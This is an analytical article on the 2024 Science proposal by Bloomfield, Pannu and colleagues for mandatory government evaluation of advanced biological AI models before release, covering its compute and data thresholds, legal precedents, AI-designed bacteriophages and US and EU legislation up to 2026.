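# The 2024 Science Proposal to Evaluate Advanced Biological AI Models Before Release

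## What the article proposed

*AI and biosecurity* (2024), by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, is a three-page policy article in the journal *Science*. Its ten authors work in public health, medicine, law and data science at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security or Stanford University. They asked national governments to require a safety evaluation of a small class of AI models trained on biological data before developers release them, and to restrict access to a model if the results call for it. They were concerned that AI could help someone make a new or enhanced pathogen capable of causing a major epidemic or a pandemic, a danger they described as mostly still in the future.

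### Models trained on biology

A biological AI model is trained on biological data, such as DNA sequences or protein structures, and used to predict or design biological molecules. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. Other models propose new proteins with a desired shape or function, or learn general patterns from DNA that researchers use for many purposes. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, catalogued nearly a hundred biological models. For the vast majority, the developers had put both the code and the model weights online. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Researchers call a model released this way open-weight.

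Many biological AI models use the same basic design as chatbots, the transformer, but differ in their training data and output. A chatbot is trained mostly on text and produces text, so an attacker would mainly use it to explain what others already know. A biological AI model produces a sequence, a structure or a score, which means little to a layperson but may be new to science. The line between the two is blurry because some language models are trained partly on protein and gene databases. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore use a broad definition, covering any model that can meaningfully manipulate a large amount of biological data.

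The article's central example comes from gene therapy, where doctors use a harmless virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. The article argues that a model able to design such a virus could also help design a more dangerous one that escapes the immunity vaccines provide. Specialists call such technology dual-use because the same capability can serve beneficial or harmful purposes. TIME's report on the article made a similar point about vaccines, that a model must learn what is harmful before it can design a safe one.

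### The setting in mid-2024

Governments had already begun to act on AI and biology, though mainly by asking for information. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, since revoked. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies building the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training runs, their protection of the weights, and the results of safety tests, including any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the requirement applied at a much lower level of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies had to report this information but did not need approval to release a model. The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of overseeing models that might contribute to biological and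 similar threats, including possible requirements for safety evaluations, so the *Science* proposal in effect addressed a question the White House had already raised.

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) had also announced a US AI Safety Institute, inside the federal standards agency NIST, to develop standards for testing AI models. (In 2025 the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.) The UK government launched its own institute the same week, promising in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* to test new kinds of frontier AI before and after release. According to TIME, though, the British institute's early work on biological risk dealt largely with general-purpose language models rather than biology-specific systems.

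Scientists had meanwhile written voluntary commitments for themselves, known as Responsible AI x Biodesign. These grew out of an AI safety summit that the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington convened in October 2023. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) lists the institute's director David Baker, the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold and the Harvard geneticist George Church among the early signatories. By August 2024, the commitments had 175 signatories.

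*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) contains ten commitments. Signatories promise, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for hazards, to keep evaluating the capabilities of their own protein-design software, to reduce any meaningful risks they find, and to report worrying research practices. Cicero and Inglesby, the *Science* article's two most senior Johns Hopkins authors, signed it as supporters, on a separate list.

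Bloomfield and colleagues describe the signatories as having committed to evaluate models before release, which is slightly stronger than the statement's wording. The statement does include a duty to assess risks before sharing software widely, but its commitments mention pre-release evaluation only as one possible way to carry out the fifth, and signatories may act on each commitment however they choose. The signatories also hold that the benefits of current protein-design AI far outweigh its potential for harm, and that nobody should overstate risks as an excuse to limit open science, so many people could sign the statement without wanting a regulator.

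The *Science* authors call the commitments important but insufficient. They point out that society does not rely on scientists' goodwill alone to protect human research subjects or to contain live Ebola virus safely. They also doubt the commitments are enough because academics feel pressure to publish quickly, model developers seldom have expertise in biosecurity, and there is no standard method for assessing the risk.

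Later figures lend this some support. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024 and found a documented risk assessment for only 2.5% of them. More than half of those were frontier language models, for which such checks are now standard practice. Many of the 1,196 are narrow tools, for drug chemistry for example, that may never have needed an assessment, and Epoch AI did not sort the models by whether their makers had signed the commitments. Still, the figures show that checking before release has not become routine in the field.

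### The proposal

The article's main proposal was for national governments to pass legislation. In the United States, this would give a federal agency the authority to put certain models through an independent biosafety and biosecurity evaluation before release and to impose safety measures if needed. The article did not specify the agency, which would work with the AI Safety Institute to design the tests and would need enough money to review models quickly.

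The power would apply only to what the authors call advanced biological models, which are roughly those trained with enormous computing power on a great deal of biological data, or with less computing power on especially sensitive data. All other models would be exempt because the authors think trying to control a very wide range of AI research would probably do more harm than good. Regulators could change the definition, within limits, as the technology changes. For instance, a system that can run laboratory experiments by itself might one day need evaluation even if its makers had never trained it directly on biological data.

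Evaluators would look for capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could contribute substantially to a pandemic-scale harm, and would set in advance the level of performance that counts as worrying. If a model reached that level, officials would decide "with a presumption toward openness" whether to restrict it, for example by limiting who may use it or by requiring the developer to keep the weights private and offer access through an online interface. This seems to put the burden of justifying a restriction on the government, whereas a drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it.

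The rules would apply regardless of who funded the research. This is probably the sharpest break with existing practice, because US oversight of risky biology has mostly been a condition of federal grants. The authors want the rules to reach this far because companies build some of the leading models, including AlphaFold, and the rising cost of computation is likely to push more of the work into industry.

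Besides the evaluations, the authors want best practices for sharing large new datasets on dangerous traits of pathogens, such as viral genomes paired with data on how easily each virus spreads. They suggest drawing on the National Institutes of Health's policies for certain human genomic data. They also support a legal requirement for synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check their customers and orders.

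The authors want governments to harmonize their standards internationally, partly so that developers cannot move to the country with the loosest rules. In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), Inglesby compared this to how countries already approach other safety and security issues in science. However, the authors write that the countries with the most advanced AI should put effective evaluation first, without waiting for agreement, even if this makes standards somewhat less uniform across countries.

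The three-page article does not set a time limit for reviews, specify a penalty for skipping one, or describe an appeals process. Because release triggers the evaluation, a model used only by a company's own staff would apparently not be evaluated, whatever its capabilities.

### Would a US law reach the developers?

To find out where biological AI models come from, the authors manually recorded the countries where each publication's authors worked, using the publications in Epoch AI's first dataset. Of 59 publications, 83% had authors in just four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Germany. Some 58% had an author working in the United States, 19% in the United Kingdom, and 14% each in China and Germany. Of the 20 models with the most training compute, 18 had a US-based author, and one of the other two was a modified version of a model from the US company Meta.

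The authors conclude that the United States is a promising place to start. That looks fair for 2024, although their method slightly overstates the American share because a paper counts if it has even one US coauthor. But the largest model in the dataset trained mainly on biological sequences, xTrimoPGLM-100B, came from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research. In Epoch AI's newer survey, the United States and China together account for the majority of models, and universities still produce far more of them than companies do. Companies are much more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classes as notable, but that group includes the big general-purpose language models, so it only partly supports the authors' forecast of a shift to industry.

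### The precedents

Bloomfield and colleagues say their approach has substantial precedent, and cite rules on human subjects, laboratory animals, dual-use research and drug trials. Some of these rules resemble the proposal much more closely than others.

The rules on human subjects and animals show that scientists can accept formal review before a project begins. But these rules are meant to protect the people and animals in the study, and they do not cover what a stranger might later do with the published result. The reviewers also usually sit on a committee at the researcher's own institution.

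Oversight of dual-use research of concern does address that question, so it is the closest match in subject. It covers a small fraction of life-sciences work that could bring both benefit and serious harm. The version in circulation when the article appeared, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), applied to federally funded research with actual biological agents and toxins, and left computer models to voluntary guidance. The *Science* article proposed going further on both the funding limit and the treatment of computer models. The replacement policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), still works mainly through federal funding and does not prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

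The authors cite the Food and Drug Administration only to show that research rules can bind private firms, since the agency requires ethical conduct in any human trial that a company uses to support a drug application. They do not cite the FDA's better-known power to keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it works safely, which is much closer to what they propose. Their passing remark about Ebola may also be a better precedent than some of the four they formally offer, because federal law regulates who may possess, use or transfer the most dangerous pathogens, with or without a grant. But those rules cover physical materials, and the proposal would be new in having a government test software before its developers may publish it, which none of these examples involves.

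### Authors, funders and the argument

The article discloses that three of its ten authors, Madelena Ng, Ashley Lewis and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, had also helped create Evo, a model trained on genomes. Evo's creators had warned that it could speed the development of harmful synthetic microorganisms. Grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and pandemic preparedness, supported four of the authors, including Bloomfield, Cicero and Inglesby. Other funding came from the philanthropic organization Effective Giving, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and the National Institutes of Health.

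The authors concede that the models of 2024 may not have been able to contribute substantially to making a pandemic pathogen. Good data on what makes pathogens dangerous were scarce, and a model trained only on what exists in nature may struggle to go far beyond it. But scientists can already produce such data, they reply, and will soon produce more of it at lower cost, while some models show signs of extrapolating to designs unlike anything in nature. Cicero told TIME that the risks could materialize within 20 years and perhaps much sooner. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

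1. The danger is near enough that governments should act now, before anyone has demonstrated it.
2. Voluntary commitments by developers are not enough to contain it.
3. Regulators can pick out the few risky models without burdening the rest of the field.
4. Evaluating those models before release, and limiting access to some of them, would reduce the risk.
5. Synthesis screening alone would not reduce it enough.

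Governments should therefore make pre-release evaluation of advanced biological models compulsory.

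## Whether the danger justifies binding rules now

### Why the authors would not wait

Bloomfield and colleagues argued for acting now, although they expected the biological models of 2024 to pass the tests they wanted governments to impose. The genome models of the time gave only a "blurry image" of a bacterial genome, and scientists still had to find out in the laboratory whether a design worked.

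The models mainly lacked data on dangerous traits. A model can hardly learn what makes a virus spread unless somebody has measured how well many viruses spread and matched the results to their genomes. The field had no automated way to do this in quantity. The authors expected robotic laboratories to supply this data. They admitted that nobody could forecast when, but because the ingredients "may already exist or soon will", they wanted a system of oversight in place first.

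The article's prediction about laboratories has held up fairly well. Pannu (2025), one of its two lead authors, cited two examples in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, testimony to a House subcommittee: a $47 million federal contract for a fully autonomous microbiology laboratory and a Google DeepMind plan for an automated laboratory in Britain. Pannu did not describe either as a source of data on dangerous pathogens, but the equipment is the kind the article predicted.

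The authors' claim that some models could already go beyond what exists in nature had weaker support in 2024. The two papers they cite are about designing proteins and other molecules. A virus has to do much more than a protein, because it must enter a cell, copy itself and reach another host.

The argument also has a gap, because uncertain timing alone would have justified a law in 2004 as well. Justifying one now also requires some sign that the capability is getting closer, and the law must impose little burden if the danger turns out to be remote. The proposal addresses the burden by keeping the law narrow. Most of the signs of progress have appeared since it was written.

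### The case for understanding the capability first

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who helps run George Mason University's graduate program in biodefense, disagreed with the proposal. She told an audience that "we absolutely need to better understand the capability itself" before anyone regulates biological models, Axios reported. She also thought people had come to believe that AI makes biological weapons easy to produce, when producing them is very complicated.

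The historical record mostly supports Ouagrham-Gormley's view of the difficulty. A report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), the Washington think tank that hosted her remarks, found that terrorists and lone attackers have repeatedly tried to use biological weapons, but with limited success because the weapons are so hard to build and use. Cicero, speaking at the same event, replied that people should listen to what AI developers expect from the next generation of models. She added that automated laboratories, some of them run remotely, might let people with less expertise work by trial and error. This worry is reasonable, but it is a forecast and does not address the complaint that nobody has measured the capability.

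A better reply is that evaluating models is a way to measure the danger. An agency that tested every advanced biological model before release would gather much of the knowledge that Ouagrham-Gormley wants, without assuming that any particular model is dangerous.

However, this reply doesn't by itself justify a compulsory law. Most developers of biological models publish their weights, so a government laboratory can already download and study the models without permission. If learning about the models were the only aim, funding for testing would be enough. Nobody can recall published weights, so a legal duty to test models before release adds the chance to stop a dangerous one before thousands of people have copies. The case for a compulsory law therefore depends on how likely it is that some future model will fail its test, and how bad its release would be.

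Her objection also applies more strongly to restricting models than to examining them, which requires little prior understanding. To restrict a model, an agency must first decide what level of performance is dangerous, and a model's score on a harmless stand-in task may be weak evidence of what a person could do with it in a laboratory. Congress could let the agency examine models now and withhold the power to restrict them until the tests are good enough. That would meet most of what she asked for, but the agency could not act if it found something alarming before then.

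### What biological models could do in early 2025

In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, assessed whether AI tools could do three increasingly difficult tasks: design a single molecule such as a toxin, make an existing pathogen more harmful, and design a new virus. The committee concluded that the tools could design simple molecules, including harmful ones, but not a virus that copies itself. For changes to existing pathogens, it found the data too limited and noisy, and the biology too complex, for accurate prediction.

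The committee's examples show how large the data problem is. AlphaFold learned from several hundred thousand protein structures, which laboratories worked out one by one over decades. Scientists have shared more than 15 million genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19, but have measured the relevant traits for only a small fraction of them. Gene-therapy viruses are among the few with good data linking genomes to behavior. Even with these viruses, researchers who want to change which cells a virus enters must use AI to propose many versions and test them over several rounds. The committee also suspected that the evolution of a newly made virus might remain unpredictable however much the tools improve.

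The committee held that biological models do not affect the bottleneck in physical production at all. That seems slightly too strong, because the committee also found that these tools reduce the number of designs a laboratory has to test, and testing was a large part of the bottleneck it described.

Ouagrham-Gormley could find support in the same chapter, because the committee reported a "distinct lack" of studies on the risks of biological AI tools. Most existing risk studies dealt with chatbots. The committee named four developments that governments should watch for:

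- models that accurately predict how a pathogen spreads and causes disease
- AI design of complete infectious agents that can replicate
- designs that need little or no laboratory testing
- better automated laboratories run by AI

### The AI-designed viruses

The second development on that list arrived later the same year, in a harmless form. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported the first working virus genomes designed by generative AI. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people, animals or plants. Many news outlets covered the study as new when *Science* published it in August 2026. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* pointed out that the paper had been public since September 2025, so the 2025 paper and the 2026 coverage describe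 the same experiment.

The team, from Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute, used two versions of Evo, the genome model that three of the *Science* policy authors had helped create. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* reports that the models had learned from the genomes of more than two million phages, and that the team used a well-known phage, ΦX174, as a template. The researchers generated thousands of candidate genomes and chose nearly 300 to make. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the team built 285 of them, and that 16 produced phages that reproduced and killed bacteria. Some of these phages outcompeted ΦX174, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant to it.

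Independent scientists disagreed about what this meant for safety. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, saw serious regulatory and safety concerns. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, thought the risk was lower than with ordinary language models because so few designs worked and a laboratory had to test each one. He also expected the data available to genome models to remain limited, contrary to Bloomfield and colleagues' prediction. Simon Jackson, who leads a phage research group at Waikato University in New Zealand, noted that half of the working phages had picked up mutations, so natural evolution had probably helped finish the designs.

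An open review on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on papers before journals publish them, pointed out that the researchers had not compared the AI with explicit baselines, so it is difficult to judge how much of the success was due to the model. The working phages were also more than 90% similar to existing ones. A simpler way of varying a known genome might also have produced some working phages, which would make the experiment weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

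A success rate of about 6% was enough because phages, unlike dangerous human viruses, are quick and safe to test. Phages also have small genomes, there are plenty of genomes to learn from, and success is simple to measure because the bacteria die. Designing phages was therefore close to the easiest possible case, and Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* is right that it does not show AI can design a pandemic virus.

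Even so, the result matters for the argument about timing because it shows how quickly a careful expert assessment of AI's limits in biology can become outdated. The National Academies committee had written that AI tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus. Within months that was no longer true, at least for a small phage with a natural template to start from. The committee's narrower conclusion, about agents that could cause an epidemic, still stands.

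### How near the danger looks in 2026

The most recent expert judgments are cautious about both dismissing and overstating the danger. In August 2026, the research organization RAND published a report on preventing AI-enabled biological attacks. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes the RAND report's lead author, Steph Guerra, as saying that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Her words could mean that none of the worst thresholds has been crossed, or that a few dangerous ones have. On either reading, she did not say that AI can already design a pandemic.

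In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). But the question covered all kinds of AI, and the respondents worried most about less-skilled attackers, so the survey is poor evidence about specialized biological models.

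The same caution applies to most evidence from chatbots. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial tested whether a chatbot can help a beginner carry out known procedures, but the concern in the *Science* proposal was that a biological model could help a capable scientist make something new. Pannu describes chatbots as increasing the number of people who could carry out an attack, and biological models as "raising the ceiling of harm".

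The two problems may not stay separate for long. AI agents, which carry out long tasks independently, are becoming able to operate biological software for users. Owens reported that Anthropic's Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, a step in drug development that usually requires a specialist.

Nobody knows how quickly the remaining gap will close. Allison Berke, a senior engineer at RAND, asked in Scientific American whether early signs that models can design viruses would mean they could do so fully in a year, or in six months. She also said it was unclear whether a model needs data on a particular kind of virus or could design a dangerous one from general data. If general data were enough, the shortage of specialized data would offer much less protection than the 2024 article assumed.

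The best argument for starting early may be that governments move slowly. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the federal policy on dual-use research. The replacement did not come out until 2026, and as late as July of that year, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) could not establish whether it existed. Replacing that policy required no vote in Congress and no new science, whereas a law on biological models would require a vote, an agency, trained staff and tests that do not yet exist. If Berke's six months is even possible, a government that waits for proof of danger will probably act too late.

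The evidence gives fairly good support for creating the legal authority and testing capacity now. It gives little support for restricting any biological model that exists today, but Bloomfield and colleagues did not ask for that.

### Whether voluntary checks are enough

A law would be unnecessary if developers already checked their models reliably, but Epoch AI found a documented risk assessment for only 2.5% of recent biological models. Pannu told Congress that developers often release new models without basic safety assessments, but that claim relied on earlier work by Epoch AI, so it is not independent confirmation.

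The share of advanced biological models that someone has assessed would be a more useful number, since the proposal would cover only advanced models. Voluntary practice among prominent developers looks better than one would expect from the 2.5% figure. Evo's creators excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Other leading developers have also removed data on viruses or toxins, according to Pannu. The phage team deliberately chose a virus that cannot hurt people.

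But each team decided for itself what was safe enough. Pannu noted that no government-backed panel of experts had told developers which data to worry about. In a commentary that *Science* published alongside the phage study, Inglesby and his Johns Hopkins colleague Moritz Hanke praised the exclusion of dangerous viruses from Evo's training data but warned that others could partly undo it by training the model further, though how easily is an open question. Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on biotechnology safeguards, told *Scientific American* that "we're running on a lot of goodwill".

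No source here describes a biological model that caused harm because its makers skipped an assessment, so voluntary commitments have not visibly failed so far. The worry is that one careless or hurried team could cause harm, and commitments signed by careful people do little to prevent that.

The 2024 article gives three reasons for distrusting voluntary assessment, but only the pressure to publish quickly is clearly a reason for a law. A laboratory that stops to test its model may lose credit to a rival that does not, and a rule that binds both removes this disadvantage. The other two reasons are a lack of biosecurity expertise and a lack of standard tests, and a law can't supply either by itself. Sixteen months after the article, Pannu acknowledged that there was still no comprehensive shared understanding of which capabilities are dangerous or how to evaluate them. Compulsory evaluation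 would help with this only if it came with enough money and staff to develop the tests.

### What the US government has done since 2024

Federal policy first moved away from the proposal. President Trump revoked the Biden order on AI in January 2025, ending the duty to report on large models trained mainly on biological sequences. CAISI, the federal testing center, works with companies through voluntary agreements, and no federal law requires them to give it their safety test results. Pannu welcomed its work with the big AI companies on language models but pointed out that biological models had not received the same treatment.

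In that testimony, from December 2025, Pannu asked Congress to give CAISI the authority to define which capabilities of biological models are dangerous, and to revisit the list at least every six months. CAISI would also develop pre-release tests for those capabilities and link the results to safety standards. For a future model with a general ability to design working viruses, those standards might require the developer to keep the code or weights private.

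This is a softer request than the one in *Science*. Pannu wanted CAISI to be able to define the risky models and build the tests, but did not plainly ask Congress to make every developer of such a model submit it for evaluation. The change may reflect political caution or an admission that the tests have to come first. If it is the latter, one of the proposal's lead authors has moved somewhat closer to Ouagrham-Gormley's position.

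Congress had not acted on the proposal by the summer of 2026. The Congressional Research Service found in July that no federal law gave any agency broad authority over AI, in biology or in general. The bills it described dealt with subjects such as standards for biological data, the security of DNA synthesis and a national network of automated laboratories. By its account, none would require developers to have biological models evaluated before release.

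Lawmakers have been busier since June 2026, though mostly with general-purpose AI:

- In late June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
- In September, senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill, as LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported.
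- In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing, which Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes.
- In November, 26 House members founded an AI safety caucus. Seven were Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, called notable because the White House has firmly opposed regulating AI.

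Recent cyber incidents, and the fear that companies are losing control of their most powerful models, explain much of this interest. A law written in response might still help the *Science* proposal, since it could give CAISI powers that Congress later extends to biology. But it could just as easily define AI to exclude biological models, as existing state and European laws mostly do.

### Whether any existing law covers biological models

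California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that their models help with biological weapons. But it covers only general-purpose models trained on broad data with enormous computing power. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws were written for large AI companies, but most biological models come from universities, which have no AI revenue near New York's threshold.

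The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring evaluation. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce any systemic risks. But a general-purpose model must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the European Commission's guidelines mainly cover models that generate language, images or video. A model that only produces DNA sequences would normally not qualify. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

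These laws cover a chatbot that is good at biology, but none of them requires anyone to evaluate a specialized biological model before its release. Yet Owens reports that RAND's Guerra is more worried about openly available biological tools and data than about those that companies keep private.

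## Which models would be covered

A law that requires evaluation has to tell developers which models to submit. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed two criteria for an advanced biological model, and a model would need to meet only one of them:

1. Its developers trained it with very large computing resources, "for example" more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data.
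2. Its developers trained it with at least some lower amount of computing on especially sensitive biological data that are not widely accessible. The authors' example is new data linking the genes of viruses to traits that could let them spread in a pandemic.

The only number in the proposed definition, 10^26, is an example. The definition doesn't specify how much data counts as very large, or how little computing would be enough under the second criterion. Regulators would have to decide both, and could later revise the definition within limits.

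### Applying the criteria to four models

The table applies the criteria to two real models and two hypothetical ones, taking 10^26 as the threshold.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | First criterion | Second criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.25 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Small model trained on unpublished data linking viral genes to traits | Far lower | No | Yes |
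| General-purpose AI agent that operates biological software | Varies | Probably not | No, unless its training included such data |

ESM3, a model that designs proteins, was released in mid-2024, shortly before the *Science* article appeared. Its developers wrote in Biohub's *ESM3* that they believed no biological model had ever used more computing. ESM3 used less than one-ninetieth of the computing set as the threshold in the first criterion, so if they were right, no biological model met that criterion at the time.

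Evo 2, the successor to the genome model Evo, followed in 2025. The figure in the table comes from *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues. It matches a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for each unit of training data. Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, and six times their product is about 2.25 × 10^24. The threshold of 10^26 is about 44 times higher. But Evo 2 used nearly 180 times as much computing as the first Evo, so another increase of that size would put a successor over the threshold.

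The second criterion would not cover either model. The Evo 2 team published its training data, which excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. ESM3's developers trained it on billions of natural proteins, and nothing in their account suggests that they had private data on what makes viruses spread.

The second criterion would cover a small model that a university laboratory trained on its own unpublished measurements of how a human virus's genes affect its spread, even if the training cost very little. However, the agency might never hear of the model, because only the laboratory would know what data it had used. *The time window before biological AI spreads* makes the related point that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model has gained from a dataset they cannot see.

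Because of the words "not widely accessible", the same model would also no longer qualify if the laboratory published its measurements before training it. This exclusion may reflect the view that there is little point in testing one model when anybody could train another like it. But the law would then stop applying just as the danger spread, so the second criterion needs a separate rule about publishing the data.

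General-purpose agents are the hardest case. Such an agent could fit the proposal's broad definition of a biological model, but the proposal's two criteria are narrower because both depend on biological training data. An agent trained mainly on text might exceed 10^26 operations and still meet neither. The proposal anticipates an extension to systems that run laboratory experiments by themselves, but this would not cover an agent that only operates design software.

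It is also unclear whom the agency would evaluate when an AI agent uses biological design software made by someone else. The agent's developer may never have trained a biological model, and the software's makers may have released it years before the agent existed. The agent and the software could each pass a test alone but do something worrying together. The most natural solution is to test the agent with the software it is likely to use, but there are hundreds of biological models, too many to test every combination.

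### The lower threshold for biological models

The article's example threshold of 10^26 comes from Biden's revoked 2023 order on AI, which applied it to models in general. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the order set a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower. The article does not mention the lower threshold or explain why it uses the higher one.

A threshold of 10^23 operations would cover the largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2, as well as the Chinese protein model xTrimo, which Brixi and colleagues put at 6 × 10^23. At 10^26, the agency would have had no biological models to test under the first criterion in 2024. It would then have learned little about the field, which weakens one of the better arguments for acting early.

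The lower number soon returned in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), a submission to the US AI Safety Institute from the center where Inglesby and Cicero work. In December 2024, less than four months after the *Science* article, the center recommended scrutiny for three kinds of biological model:

- models whose developers claim a capability of concern
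- models trained on highly sensitive biological data
- models trained with more than 10^23 operations

The center's request differed slightly from the article's. Scrutiny could mean a full evaluation before release, or it could mean an expert review of a model's purpose and training data without testing its output. A lower threshold is easier to justify when the first step requires so little work.

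The new trigger, claimed capabilities, fills a gap. It would apply to a small model trained on public data if its developers announced that it could, for example, predict which changes help a virus escape immunity. It might also apply to an agent. Developers already publish test results to show how good their models are, so officials would often have the evidence they need. But a developer who wanted to avoid review could describe a model more modestly, although this would hurt academics who need to impress journals and funders.

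Any fixed threshold will separate some models that are nearly alike. The smaller version of Evo 2, with 6.5 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion letters of training data, took about 9.4 × 10^22 operations by the same rule of thumb. About 7% more training would have put it over 10^23. The center acknowledged that the threshold would need regular revision, partly because better chips and algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

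### Is computing power a good guide to risk?

The main objection to both thresholds predates the article. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues argued in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) that computing thresholds suit large language models much better than biological ones. Their example was RoseTTAFold, a popular model that predicts protein structures. Its developers trained it on eight graphics processors in four weeks, which would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices. The training used at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/270 of the lower threshold. Many laboratories could afford to train a similar model, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a leading chatbot.

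The example shows that a useful biological model can be cheap. A model able to help cause a pandemic might cost more, since predicting the shape of one protein is much easier than designing a virus.

Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, gave a reason to think that dangerous models might be small too. They called computing power a "flawed proxy" for dual-use potential, and an especially poor one in biology, where the relevant capabilities often depend more on precise biochemical understanding than on breadth. They wrote as members of the Rosetta Commons, a network of more than 100 laboratories that develops protein-design software, including RoseTTAFold. They therefore know these models well, and might also be subject to the rules. Samuel Curtis is an author of both papers, so they should not count as two independent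 objections.

A computing threshold still has some merit as a first filter. ESM3's developers compared versions with 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters on a difficult protein-design task, and the larger versions solved more of the problems. Nobody can predict everything a large, general model of biology will be able to do, which is a reason to evaluate such models before release. A threshold is also easy to apply. Developers can estimate their computing before they start, officials can check the estimate without making judgments about biology, and most small academic models are automatically exempt.

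The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security expected the models with the most computing power to be the most capable in general, but warned that smaller models with a particular worrying skill might be the most dangerous. It therefore recommended against relying on computing power alone to decide which models to cover.

That objection seems right, and it rules out a law based on computing alone, but the *Science* article never proposed one. A law with both criteria would have to rely mostly on the one about data, which the article left the vaguest. An agency cannot apply that criterion without knowing which data are especially sensitive and whether such data make a model more dangerous.

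### What happens when developers leave out viral data

The best evidence on the second point comes from developers who removed viral data from their own models. The ESM3 team trained one version of the model without potentially worrying viral proteins and another with them, then checked both versions' predictions of how mutations would affect viral proteins against laboratory measurements. The version trained without the viral data did worse on viruses, but the omission did not unduly harm its performance on other proteins. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers also removed viral data from the small version they released openly.

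Brixi and colleagues found a stronger effect in Evo 2. The model was poor at predicting the genomes of the kinds of virus they had left out of its training data. Its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with measurements of how well those proteins worked. They also tried to generate proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the results were effectively random. Pannu, Ng and Hernandez-Boussard co-wrote both the 2024 *Science* article and the Evo 2 paper, so these tests were not an outside check.

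The ESM3 result is the clearer of the two because it comes from comparing versions of the same model. Together, the results are good evidence that what a model learns about viruses depends heavily on whether its training data included them. But further training can partly undo the protection gained by leaving them out.

The Johns Hopkins center cites a study that found the opposite. Researchers removed whole categories of protein shapes from the training data of OpenFold, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold, and the model predicted the missing shapes almost as well as before. One possible explanation for both results is that the same physical rules govern how all proteins fold, so a model can learn them from any large sample, while a virus's success depends on details that only data on viruses reveal. Nobody has shown that this explanation is correct.

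These experiments also tested something much broader than the second criterion. The developers removed ordinary viral sequences, many of which had been public for years. The article's main concern was new measurements linking genes to traits such as spread, and we can learn little about how much those measurements would add by removing old sequences.

### The Biosecurity Data Levels

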